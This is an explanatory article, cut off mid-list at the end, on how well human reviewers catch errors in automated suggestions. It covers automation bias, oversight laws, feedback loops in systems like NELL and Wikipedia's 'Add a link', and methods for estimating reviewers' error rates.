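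The cadets changed their answer more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a better-tested adviser would be sensible at work, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

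Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But these figures seem to count too many rounds. The cadets' total of 516 is about the number of rounds in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice, including advice that agreed with them. If so, a cadet who was right the first time and kept the answer would count as having rejected the AI's correct advice.

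How often the cadets rejected good advice can be roughly estimated. About 258 of the 516 rounds should have had correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these, so they switched in about 29. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as during practice, about 59 were wrong, and the cadets would have rejected correct advice in about half of the cases where they needed it. If their first answers were right 85% of the time, they would have rejected it in about a quarter of those cases. Rejecting good advice was therefore probably common among the cadets, but the published percentages do not measure it.

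Kahn and colleagues add a case with far worse consequences. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

### Laws that require human oversight

Many governments have responded to concerns about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that research shows people are largely unable to do what these policies require: recognise when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it. He also argued that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because it gives false reassurance about faulty systems and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who approved the decision.

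Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review both before the system came into use.

The experiments with wrong advice support the first step of Green's argument, but they do not show that people are generally unable to catch a machine's errors. The child-welfare screeners and the cardiologists did catch errors, and people who were better than the AI at a task improved on its results. They all had knowledge or evidence that the machine lacked. A defender of human oversight could therefore reply that the law should specify those conditions. Somebody would still have to test whether the conditions hold in each case, so this reply concedes a good deal to Green.

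Human oversight can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation is sometimes ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and that AI is then useful if it helps people do better than they would alone. A person can also listen to an objection and answer for the outcome. That is a reason to make someone responsible, but it doesn't show that they will notice errors.

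The European Union's AI Act takes a middle course. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and border control. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs of malfunction
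- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop it

Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

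Article 14 thus refers to the problem Green describes, and most of its list concerns what the system must allow overseers to do. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a system could satisfy every item on the list while its overseers approved nearly all of its mistakes.

Awareness of automation bias is the item that experiments have tested most directly. In a second experiment on the flight task, Skitka told some students that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make errors of omission and commission. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 among students given ordinary instructions. The explanation had no effect on how many events they missed when the aid gave no prompt, and missing prompts were more harmful than wrong ones for the mammogram readers.

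Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately verify a proposed match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. In Skitka's second experiment, adding a co-pilot to watch the same display did not reduce either kind of error. But the pairs shared the work, so each person could assume the other was watching. Separate verification guards against this, provided the second person does not know what the first decided.

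## What happens when reviewed links return to the system

In most of these experiments, nothing happened after a participant answered. In a working system, the answer often changes what the program proposes next, a cycle known as a *feedback loop*. A wrong answer can then cause errors in links the reviewer never saw.

### Where a decision goes

The system may simply store an accepted link as a fact. Suppose Catherine Marsh and Cathy Marsh are different women, but the clerk accepts a link between their records. The merged file holds both women's first names and addresses, so later records from either woman match it closely. The program can then add new prescriptions and test results from both women without further review, which makes the two histories harder to separate.

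A reviewer's decision can also become a training label, an example from which the program learns what a match looks like. The share of accepted links that are false is one minus the precision after review.

Rejected pairs can become labels for "not a match". Some of those are wrong too, because the clerk rejected a true link:

true share of rejected links = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

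For the hospital's clerk, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, the labels contain these errors:

| p | Wrong labels among accepted pairs | Wrong labels among rejected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.80 | 7.3% | 22.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.6% | 57.6% |

As the program improves, the "match" labels become more accurate but the "not a match" labels become less so. At p = 0.95, more than half of the pairs labelled "not a match" are matches, probably hard ones such as records of patients who have married and moved. A program trained on those labels would learn to reject true matches for such patients. If the clerk accepted every pair without checking at p = 0.80, 20% of the "match" labels would be false and there would be no "not a match" labels.

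Wrong acceptances also distort simpler statistics. Suppose the hospitals re-estimate the m probabilities from the clerk's matches, as the Office for National Statistics did in the census. If first names agree in 90% of the 760 true pairs the clerk accepted but in none of the 60 false ones, the estimate of m for first names drops from 0.90 to 684/820, or 0.83. Different first names then subtract 2.58 points from a pair's score instead of 3.31, and the match probability of the Marsh pair rises from 49% to 61% without any new evidence about either woman.

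Developers may also use reviewers' decisions to adjust the program's thresholds. At the launch of Wikipedia's AddLink, its developers planned to check the algorithm and adjust its thresholds if users rejected more than 30% of suggestions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. If half of the suggestions were false, reviewers like the hospital's clerk would reject 37.5% and trigger the check. More lenient reviewers, with a = 0.99 and b = 0.70, would reject only 15.5% of the same suggestions, which would not trigger it. The developers anticipated part of this problem and wanted a separate rejection rate that excluded users who accepted everything.

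A system can also use accepted links as context for later proposals. LogMap, for example, deletes links that contradict the ones its user has accepted. One program built most of a knowledge base this way, and its developers measured the accuracy of the result.

### The Never-Ending Language Learner

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) in January 2010 to read the web continuously and store what it found. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 examples of each.

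NELL then repeated a cycle in which several components proposed new facts, another promoted the best-supported ones to "beliefs", and the components retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs. To be promoted, a proposal needed either a probability above 0.9 from one component or weaker support from several. This version of NELL never removed a belief.

| Cycles | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Estimated false beliefs |
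|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Each precision figure comes from a sample of 100 beliefs, so it could be off by 6 to 10 points, far less than the total decline. Precision fell partly because NELL found the easiest facts first, and Carlson and colleagues also found that its mistakes led to further mistakes.

For example, NELL correctly classified "cookies" as a baked good. It then learned from web pages about browsers that the words "are enabled in" can follow the name of a baked good, and so it proposed "persistent cookies". Another component, which looked only at the form of a phrase, gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies". Because both components supported it, NELL classified "persistent cookies" as a baked good too. The researchers had wanted components that made unrelated errors, but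 these two had learned from the same classification.

The component that learned such phrases set its confidence in a proposal at 1 − 0.5^c, where c was the number of learned phrases that had matched it. Four phrases gave a confidence of 94%, enough for promotion without other support. The formula treats the phrases as independent evidence, although phrases learned from one misleading example are likely to be wrong about the same proposals.

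After every ten cycles, people spent a few minutes checking NELL's new inference rules, such as the rule that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball, and they approved 92% of them. But the component that used these rules was the sole source of only 1,914 of the 242,453 beliefs, less than 1%. Nobody reviewed the learned phrases, where the cookie error began, so even perfect review of the rules could not have prevented the decline.

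*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) continues the history to 2017. By then NELL held about 117 million beliefs, 3.8 million of them with high confidence, and it could delete beliefs that had lost support. Over the first 802 cycles, people made 85,088 corrections, nearly all marking a belief as false. That was about 2.4 a month for each category or relation.

To see whether NELL had become better at reading, the researchers retrained it using 12 snapshots of its knowledge base, taken between 2010 and November 2016. They judged about 11,000 of the resulting proposals and found that precision among the most confident ones had risen over the years. This shows that a program trained largely on its own output need not keep getting worse. The results are not comparable with the 90%, 71% and 57%, which measured newly stored beliefs instead of a ranked list of proposals.

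It is unclear how much the corrections contributed to the rise in accuracy. The researchers also added new components during those years, and corrections became less frequent while accuracy was rising. Mitchell and colleagues mainly credit the constraints between categories. A drink cannot be a city, for example, so NELL can use every known drink as an example of something that is not a city. Some errors survived these constraints. NELL classified phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as sports team positions with high confidence, and it had no easy way to detect the mistake.

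Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program that learns on its own can detect only whether its beliefs are consistent, not whether they are correct. Corrections from people supply outside evidence, and in later years NELL received them mostly through its website and Twitter. By early 2019, users were asking in the *NELL* Google Group about an outage of the web server.

### Showing a false link until someone accepts it

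A system that keeps no record of rejections can offer the same false link to one reviewer after another. If each accepts it with probability b, the chance that at least one of n reviewers does so is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

With b = 0.30, the chance is 30% after one showing, 51% after two and 83% after five. Here is what happens to the 1,000 patient pairs if the hospitals keep sending rejected pairs to new clerks with the same a and b:

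| Showing | True / false pairs shown | True / false pairs accepted | Precision of newly accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 / 200 | 760 / 60 | 93% |
| 2 | 40 / 140 | 38 / 42 | 48% |
| 3 | 2 / 98 | 2 / 29 | 6% |
| 4 | 0 / 69 | 0 / 21 | about 0% |
| 5 | 0 / 48 | 0 / 14 | about 0% |

The second showing recovers 38 of the 40 true pairs that the first clerk rejected, but adds 42 false ones. After five showings, the hospitals have accepted all 800 true pairs and 166 false ones, for a precision of 83%, barely better than the 80% they would have had without review.

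The calculation assumes that all false links are equally convincing. If half of them have b = 0.05 and the other half b = 0.55, the average is still 0.30, but only 60% are accepted within five showings. These include nearly all of the convincing links and a minority of the obvious mistakes.

OAbot is a tool that finds free copies of paywalled sources cited on Wikipedia. Its users could add a link or skip it but not reject it, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. After they had added 2,000 links during one Open Access Week, the queue was showing low-quality links that people had already skipped. OAbot's developers made a reject button their highest priority.

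### Wikipedia's "Add a link"

The "Add a link" task, which shows AddLink's suggestions to newcomers, records rejections. The developers originally specified that a link rejected by two users should not be shown to a third. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, that rule would lose only 0.25% of true links, compared with 5% if one rejection were enough, but it would let in 51% of false links instead of 30%.

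At first the developers did not think they needed such a block, because Wikipedia has so many articles that users would rarely meet the same one. In the discussion recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Link engineering*, one of them estimated the chance that no three users would get the same article as

e^(−t³ / 6M²)

where t is the number of completed tasks and M the number of articles. With a million articles, the chance that three users have met at one of them is about 15% after 10,000 tasks and 74% after 20,000. Users were then making about 3,000 suggested edits a week. However, the formula only predicts when the first such meeting is likely, and a shared article matters only if it contains a rejected link. The developer had in any case already written code for the block.

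The block covers one link in one article, so the same bad suggestion can still appear in other articles. If a program suggests the same wrong link in 100 articles and b is 0.30, about 30 of them will end up with it, even if nobody sees any suggestion twice. A Swedish editor quoted on Wikimedia Phabricator complained of rejecting links for the word "Lika" for several years and asked for a list of words that the program should never link.

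Accepted links can also influence later suggestions by becoming part of Wikipedia's articles. Gerlach and colleagues built AddLink's list of possible targets from links already in Wikipedia and trained its classifier on them. The program considers a phrase only if at least 6.5% of its appearances are links. When the developers rebuild these data, each accepted link that editors haven't removed adds to the evidence for making similar links elsewhere.

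The record of newcomers' answers has no such correction. According to a 2026 ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the system stops showing a suggestion that a newcomer has declined, but counts an accepted one as a success even if an experienced editor later removes the link. It can then offer the same link to the next newcomer. As a result, an editor removed the same link to a hockey association from the Cecil Duncan article three times.

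This arrangement favours convincing mistakes. Suppose a single refusal blocks a link, and an experienced editor removes the link each time it is accepted. A false link that reviewers accept 5% of the time (b = 0.05) has a one in 8,000 chance of being accepted three times, but one with b = 0.55 has about a one in six chance. The ticket, which is still open, proposes blocking any suggestion that an editor has reverted and using reverted links as negative examples in training.

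The results for newcomers were nevertheless good. English Wikipedia's editors had asked for a gradual introduction, so researchers could compare a group that had the task with one that didn't (Wikimedia Phabricator). In the 2025 analysis, newcomers on the mobile site who had the task were 33.7% more likely to make a first edit that other editors left in place, and their revert rate was 19.6% lower (Wikimedia Phabricator).

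This suggests that the task helps newcomers make acceptable edits, but it does not measure how accurately they judge links. Adding a suggested link is easier than rewriting a paragraph, so the task could lower newcomers' revert rate even if they accepted every suggestion.

The change was much smaller after all newer registered editors got access in September 2025. The share of their edits that survived for 48 hours rose from 82.9% in the month before to 83.7% in the month after. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, this was not a controlled experiment and other events may have contributed. A wrong link also counted as a constructive edit if nobody removed it within 48 hours.

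Revert rates depend on patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Structured Tasks* records that in 2022, editors on the Arabic, Spanish and Russian Wikipedias complained that these tasks produced too many edits to patrol and that the edits were of low quality and value. If patrollers can't keep up, the revert rate falls and the links appear to be improving. The same weakness affects a December 2025 check of the Japanese, Chinese and Urdu editions, for which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Growth Team* reports revert rates similar to those of earlier editions.

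Raising the program's threshold for suggesting links would give patrollers fewer bad links to remove. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would raise it from the default of 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.7. An article that had five suggestions might then have only one or two. Those would probably be better, but the developers would get no feedback from newcomers on the links that fell below the new threshold.

### Pairs that never get a label

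Reviewers can label only the links the system shows them. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, defines *selective labels* as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. A bank, for instance, learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it grants the loan. In link review, a patient's complaint about a stranger's test result may reveal a false link that someone accepted, but such complaints seldom reveal a true link that the program never proposed.

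Training only on the labelled pairs then gives a distorted picture of the rest. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats this as selection bias, because the labelled cases differ from the full population the program will have to work on. Statisticians can often correct for such a difference if they know what caused it, but they cannot adjust for a factor that nobody recorded, such as something a clerk noticed in the image of a paper form.

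The problem is worse for cases that never get a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that when people always decide a certain type of case the same way, its true outcome may never appear in the data. If it doesn't, nobody can measure how accurate the people or the program are on such cases. Blocking on date of birth has the same effect on true pairs with a mistyped date.

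One remedy, *random exploration*, is to show reviewers a random sample of the pairs that the program would otherwise discard. Suppose the hospitals' program scored and discarded 5,000 pairs, including 50 of the 100 true links it missed. A clerk who reviews a random 500 of these pairs should find about five true links. The sample is a tenth of the discarded pairs, so multiplying by ten gives the correct estimate of about 50. The clerk's answers also give the program examples of the links it misses.

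The estimate would be rough, since finding five links is compatible with a true total of about 15 to 115. It would also be very sensitive to false acceptances. If the clerk wrongly accepted 5% of the false pairs in the sample, about 25 false links would be added to the five true ones, and the estimate would rise to 300. Exploration therefore needs more careful review than the ordinary queue, although nearly all of its pairs are false and the work is duller.

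The other 50 missed links never reached the scoring step. They are scattered among nearly 100 million pairs, and a random sample of 500 would have about a one in 4,000 chance of including any of them. The hospitals could look for them by sampling pairs from a different blocking rule, such as surname and postcode.

Exploration can give some pairs a higher chance of selection than others. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) develops algorithms that set the probability of collecting each label as they go. They collect far fewer labels when the problem turns out to be easy, and still guarantee a limit on their worst-case losses. A linkage program could similarly sample many pairs just below its threshold and a few much further down.

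Wikipedia had a similar gap. Before its 2025 experiment, "Add a link" offered no suggestions on high-traffic pages, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Surface Structured Tasks to new editors*. Newcomers' answers therefore couldn't be used to judge how well the suggestions worked on the most-read articles, and the developers had too little data for their experiment.

### How a small bias grows in training

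The effect of wrong labels depends on how noisy they are and whether they are biased in one direction. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured both in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad than happy, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

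The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as "sad". They then trained the same type of classifier on other sets of labels to find out why the bias had grown. In the table, bias is the number of percentage points by which "sad" answers exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels | Accuracy of classifier | Bias of classifier |
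|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, leaning towards "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The bottom row shows the mechanism most clearly. If labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", a classifier predicts them best by always answering "sad". When the labels were informative about the faces, exploiting the bias would have improved the classifier's predictions very little, so the bias did not grow.

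The same could happen with links that reviewers cannot judge. Suppose the newborn records under the name John Doe contain so little evidence that clerks are guessing, and they accept 55% of the pairs. A program trained on their answers could end up accepting every such pair. The overall acceptance rate might hardly change if these pairs were a small part of the queue.

Labels from people who approve a machine's suggestions pose a different risk. Glickman and Sharot's labellers saw no suggestions, but in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, showing people GPT-4's labels roughly doubled the share of those labels that a majority of people chose. Such labels may be more consistent than people's unaided answers, so a new model trained on them might not amplify the bias much. It would still learn many of GPT-4's answers as if people had reached them independently.

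### What reviewers absorb from the program

A program can also change the judgments people make before they see its answer. In the next stage of Glickman and Sharot's experiment, 50 new participants judged each set of faces, saw the biased classifier's answer and could then change their own. When the classifier disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time.

Their first answers changed as well. Without the classifier, they had called 49.9% of the sets "sad". Over the 300 trials with it, the average rose to 56.3%, and in the last block of trials it was 61.4%. Participants had absorbed the classifier's general tendency rather than copied its individual answers, since they gave each first answer before seeing the classifier's answer to the same set.

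A chain made up only of people showed no such drift. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's switched in 11% of disagreements and stayed close to their original balance. Participants' answers also depended on how the researchers labelled the source. When the researchers told participants that the classifier was another person, the share of "sad" answers rose to only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, the share rose to a similar level, 54.6%.

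The effect may be smaller when people have more information, or when they learn the correct answer, which these participants did not. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After 30 trials with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, people's estimates shifted by about two points. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, their average overestimate was five points. They also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

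Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but their face experiment covers only one pass through the loop, from people to a classifier to new people. They did not train a second classifier on the new participants' answers, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

For a link reviewer, the most worrying result is the change in first answers. A clerk who has spent months with a program that matches people with the same surname too readily may start doing the same. Hiding the program's answers would then not make the clerk's judgement fully independent of the program. Someone who has never worked with it would be a better choice for producing reference answers.

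### When a loop corrects itself

People can pick up good habits from a program as well as bad ones. In the dots experiment, after people worked with another algorithm that was always right, the average error in their own first estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. A reviewer who sees mostly correct proposals might improve in the same way.

Training can also remove some human error. In the face experiment, people's answers were right 63% of the time, while the classifier trained on them was right 66% of the time. Different people's independent mistakes tend to cancel out when a program learns from thousands of answers. Shared tendencies remain, which is why the classifier was also more biased than the people it learned from.

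For false links already in the system, the outcome depends on how quickly people or programs remove them. Say that reviewers let in n new false links each month, that each stored false link leads to an average of g further ones, and that someone removes a share r of the stored false links. If F is the number of false links at the start of the month, the number at the end is

F + n + gF − rF

If r is greater than g, the number of false links levels off at n/(r − g). With n = 60, g = 0.05 and r = 0.20, it settles at 400. If g rises to 0.25, false links multiply faster than people remove them, and the number grows without limit. NELL's first version had r = 0, so its false beliefs could only accumulate. In practice, r is likely to fall over time because people find the obvious errors first.

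Stricter limits on careless reviewers would reduce n, but they would not remove links already in use. On Wikipedia, patrollers already do much of this removal. Feeding their reverts back to the program would also lower g, because a link that a patroller removed would no longer return to the queue or count as a success.

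## How to tell whether reviewers are catching errors

The number of false links that enter a system depends on the reviewers' false acceptance rate, *b*, which ordinary logs do not record. An organisation can estimate it by planting errors in the queue, having a second person repeat the work, or re-examining a sample of past decisions. Each method relies on assumptions that often fail, and the failures usually make reviewers look better than they are.

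### Planting false links in the queue

The most direct method is to mix *seeded items*, proposals with known answers, into the queue. Suppose the hospitals add 60 false pairs to the clerk's work and the clerk accepts 18 of them. The estimate of *b*, the share of false links the clerk accepts, is 18/60, or 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.43. Halving the width of that interval would take about 240 seeded pairs in total.

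Seeded true pairs give an estimate of *a* in the same way, but true and false seeds need separate scores. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of ways to check online workers, cites a finding that the biggest threat to this method is a very uneven mix of answers. If 95% of the seeds are true, a clerk who accepts everything scores 95% overall.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of seeds should be the square root of the number of items a person labels. For 1,000 patient pairs, that means about 32 seeds. If all 32 were false and the clerk accepted 10, the interval for *b* would run from 0.18 to 0.49. That is narrow enough to identify a clerk who approves everything, but too wide to rank two reasonably careful ones.

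A larger problem is that the seeds may be easier to catch than real errors. People tend to choose seeds whose answers they are sure of, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a method for picking highly certain items. If half of the real false links are obvious (*b* = 0.05) and half are convincing (*b* = 0.55), seeds that all resemble the obvious half would give an estimate of 0.05 for *b* instead of 0.30. Seeds taken from false links that earlier reviewers accepted would make the estimate too high, because most of those links are convincing.

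Researchers who plant errors seldom know how closely those errors resemble naturally occurring ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how these errors compare with those in real papers, so the 71% catch rate applies only to the planted errors.

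Reviewers may also recognise the seeds. Forensic laboratories have long had this problem with the proficiency tests they must take for accreditation. Analysts usually know when they are being tested, because the packaging and paperwork differ from those of real cases. *Blind testing in firearms* cites research that found that these tests are too easy and that analysts may behave differently during them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which laboratories received both declared and disguised tests and made more errors of both kinds on the disguised ones.

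Hundl and colleagues describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center disguises tests of its analysts as real cases. A separate quality division invents a suspect, an address and an offence, packs the evidence as the police would, and sends it in through the police property room. For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers leave their own prints, which the local database holds under false names. Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 disguised cases. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. Some analysts may have suspected more without saying so, but the figure suggests that a laboratory can hide most of its tests with enough care.

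The centre also has to keep its made-up cases out of real investigations. It limits the fingerprint tests to property and nonviolent crimes, because examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database. A hospital would need a similar safeguard to stop a planted link that a reviewer accepts from merging two real patients' files or becoming a training label.

Large groups of reviewers can defeat seeding by telling one another which questions repeat, since a small pool of seeds soon repeats. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) shows that colluding workers can exploit the pool's limited size to infer which questions are tests. They can then answer those carefully and rush the rest.

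Seeds can change the share of errors the clerk catches, even when the clerk doesn't recognize them as seeds. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are false, adding 60 false seeds raises the share of false links from 5% to about 10%. Because errors are then more common, the clerk may catch a larger share of them during the test than after it ends. Continuous seeding avoids this mismatch but gives the clerk more work.

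*Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists a similar test as an option. In this test, called "mystery shopping", an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

### Repeating the review blind

In a *blind review*, a second person judges the same pairs without seeing the first person's answers or the machine's. Ordinary second checks are often not blind. In a typical firearms examination at the Houston centre, the verifier can read the first examiner's notes and conclusions. In the centre's blind verifications, a manager hides them from the verifier and later compares the two results.

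Two independent reviews also let us estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. The method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician George Pólya with applying the same reasoning to two proofreaders in 1975.

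Suppose two clerks separately review one queue. The first finds 40 false links and the second finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The first clerk therefore found 20 of the second clerk's 30, or two thirds. If the first clerk finds two thirds of all false links, the 40 must be two thirds of the total, which makes the total 60. In general, with n₁ and n₂ errors found and m in common,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

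The clerks found 50 different false links between them (40 + 30 − 20), so both missed about 10. The estimate also gives each clerk's *b*, about 1/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second. With numbers this small, the total number of false links could plausibly be from 50 to 70.

The calculation assumes that the clerks miss errors independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds when both clerks tend to miss the same kinds of error. If the queue also contained 30 pairs of twins whose records neither clerk could tell apart, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20 and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 90. Something similar happened in Litvak's test, where the AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, meaning information that Litvak had deleted from a paper.

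*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on inspections of software requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. The paper recommends the jackknife estimator, a version of the method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Few organisations will pay four people to review every link, but an organisation could have four people review a sample.

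The estimate also drops if the second clerk can see the first clerk's rejections and copies some of them, because the overlap grows. With 28 links in common instead of 20, the estimated total falls from 60 to 43, and the clerks seem to have missed only one.

Wrong rejections have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. Suppose 8 of the first clerk's 40 "false" links were true, and the second clerk rightly accepted them. The first clerk then found only 32 false links, so the total should be 32 × 30 / 20, or 48, and the estimate of 60 is 25% too high. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this inflation on links between parts of a very large computer-checked proof. They compared the links a program found by searching the text against a nearly complete index of the real ones. When 81.8% of the program's links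 were real, capture-recapture gave 1.22 times the true number. With a better program, whose links were 87.4% real, it gave 1.14 times the true number.

Those ratios are one divided by the precision, as Takamatsu and colleagues point out, so anyone who knows the precision can predict the inflation. In a link review, a third person can check the rejected links and remove those rejected by mistake before anyone applies the formula. Blind spots can't be corrected this way, because nobody has a list of the errors that every reviewer missed.

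### What agreement between reviewers measures

Organisations more often report how frequently two reviewers agree. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most links are true, so researchers usually add *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but answered at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

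The climate knowledge graph that Acharya and colleagues built shows how much the two measures can differ. For each of 1,000 extracted triples, three people and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the quoted passage supported it.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 94.6% to 96.0% | 0.616 to 0.689 |
| Gemini and one person | 95.0% to 96.2% | 0.640 to 0.700 |
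| Gemini and the majority of the three people | 97.7% | 0.798 |

The two figures in the bottom row imply a chance agreement of about 89%, as happens when both sides accept about 94% of the triples. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 without reading them would therefore have agreed with the majority about 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

The same figures give a rough idea of how well the model caught unsupported triples. If the model and the majority rejected the same number, each rejected about 61, and about 50 of those were rejected by both. The model would then have accepted about 11 of the 61 triples that the majority rejected, or nearly one in five. A raw agreement of 97.7% is therefore compatible with a *b* of almost 0.2, measured against the majority.

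Acharya and colleagues conclude that the model can substitute for human validators, because it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. That is a reasonable inference about typical triples, but there is much less evidence about bad ones, only about 60 cases.

Kappa's weakness is that it changes with the precision of the queue even when the reviewers don't change. Suppose two clerks have *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.30 and make mistakes independently. If 80% of the proposals are true, they agree on 84% of pairs and kappa is 0.46. If 95% are true, they agree on 89% and kappa is 0.27. A supervisor who watched only one measure could mistake the rise in agreement for improvement or the fall in kappa for decline.

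Neither measure shows whether the reviewers are right, because two people can make the same mistake. But when two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. If they agree on 94.6% of triples, they disagree on 5.4%, and their average error rate is at least 2.7%.

Two reviewers are much more likely to make the same mistake when both have seen the same suggestion. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, for example, all five workers endorsed GPT-4's labels far more often when the screen highlighted them. Two clerks who approve every suggestion will agree on 100% of pairs. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only when reviewers reach their answers separately, from evidence good enough to decide the question.

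### When reviewers confirm everything

A reviewer's confirmation does not prove that an answer was right. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) tested an AI system that extracts details such as doses and visit schedules from clinical trial plans. To score it, they needed reference answers for hundreds of details in 23 plans.

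Babaeipour and colleagues started with three sets of answers, one from a human annotator and two from language models. A newer model, GPT-5, read each plan, chose or composed a final answer, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Two experts then checked the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also checked 24 others picked at random, and both confirmed all 24. From these results, the researchers estimate that their reference answers are about as accurate as those two people would produce working independently.

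Finding no errors in a sample of 24 answers doesn't rule out an error rate of nearly one in eight. If the true error rate were *e*, the chance of drawing 24 correct answers would be (1 − e)²⁴, which falls to 5% only when *e* reaches about 12%. To rule out an error rate above 1% by the same standard, the experts would have had to check about 300 answers and find no errors.

The 12% limit holds only if the experts noticed every error, and the model's answers they were judging may have swayed them. If they caught only 70% of wrong answers, as the hospital's clerk did, the limit rises to about 17%. If they caught half, it rises to about 23%. Having two experts check each answer helps less if the same plausible answer misleads both.

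The random sample also left out the 40 least certain answers, of which the experts overturned one in eight. A better test of the claim would have experts extract the same details from the plans without seeing any model's answer, and then compare the results.

### Estimating error rates without reference answers

When several people review the same links, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each person's *a* and *b* without any reference answers. It works by repeated correction:

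1. Guess which links are true, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct and calculate *p*, and each reviewer's *a* and *b*.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each link is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

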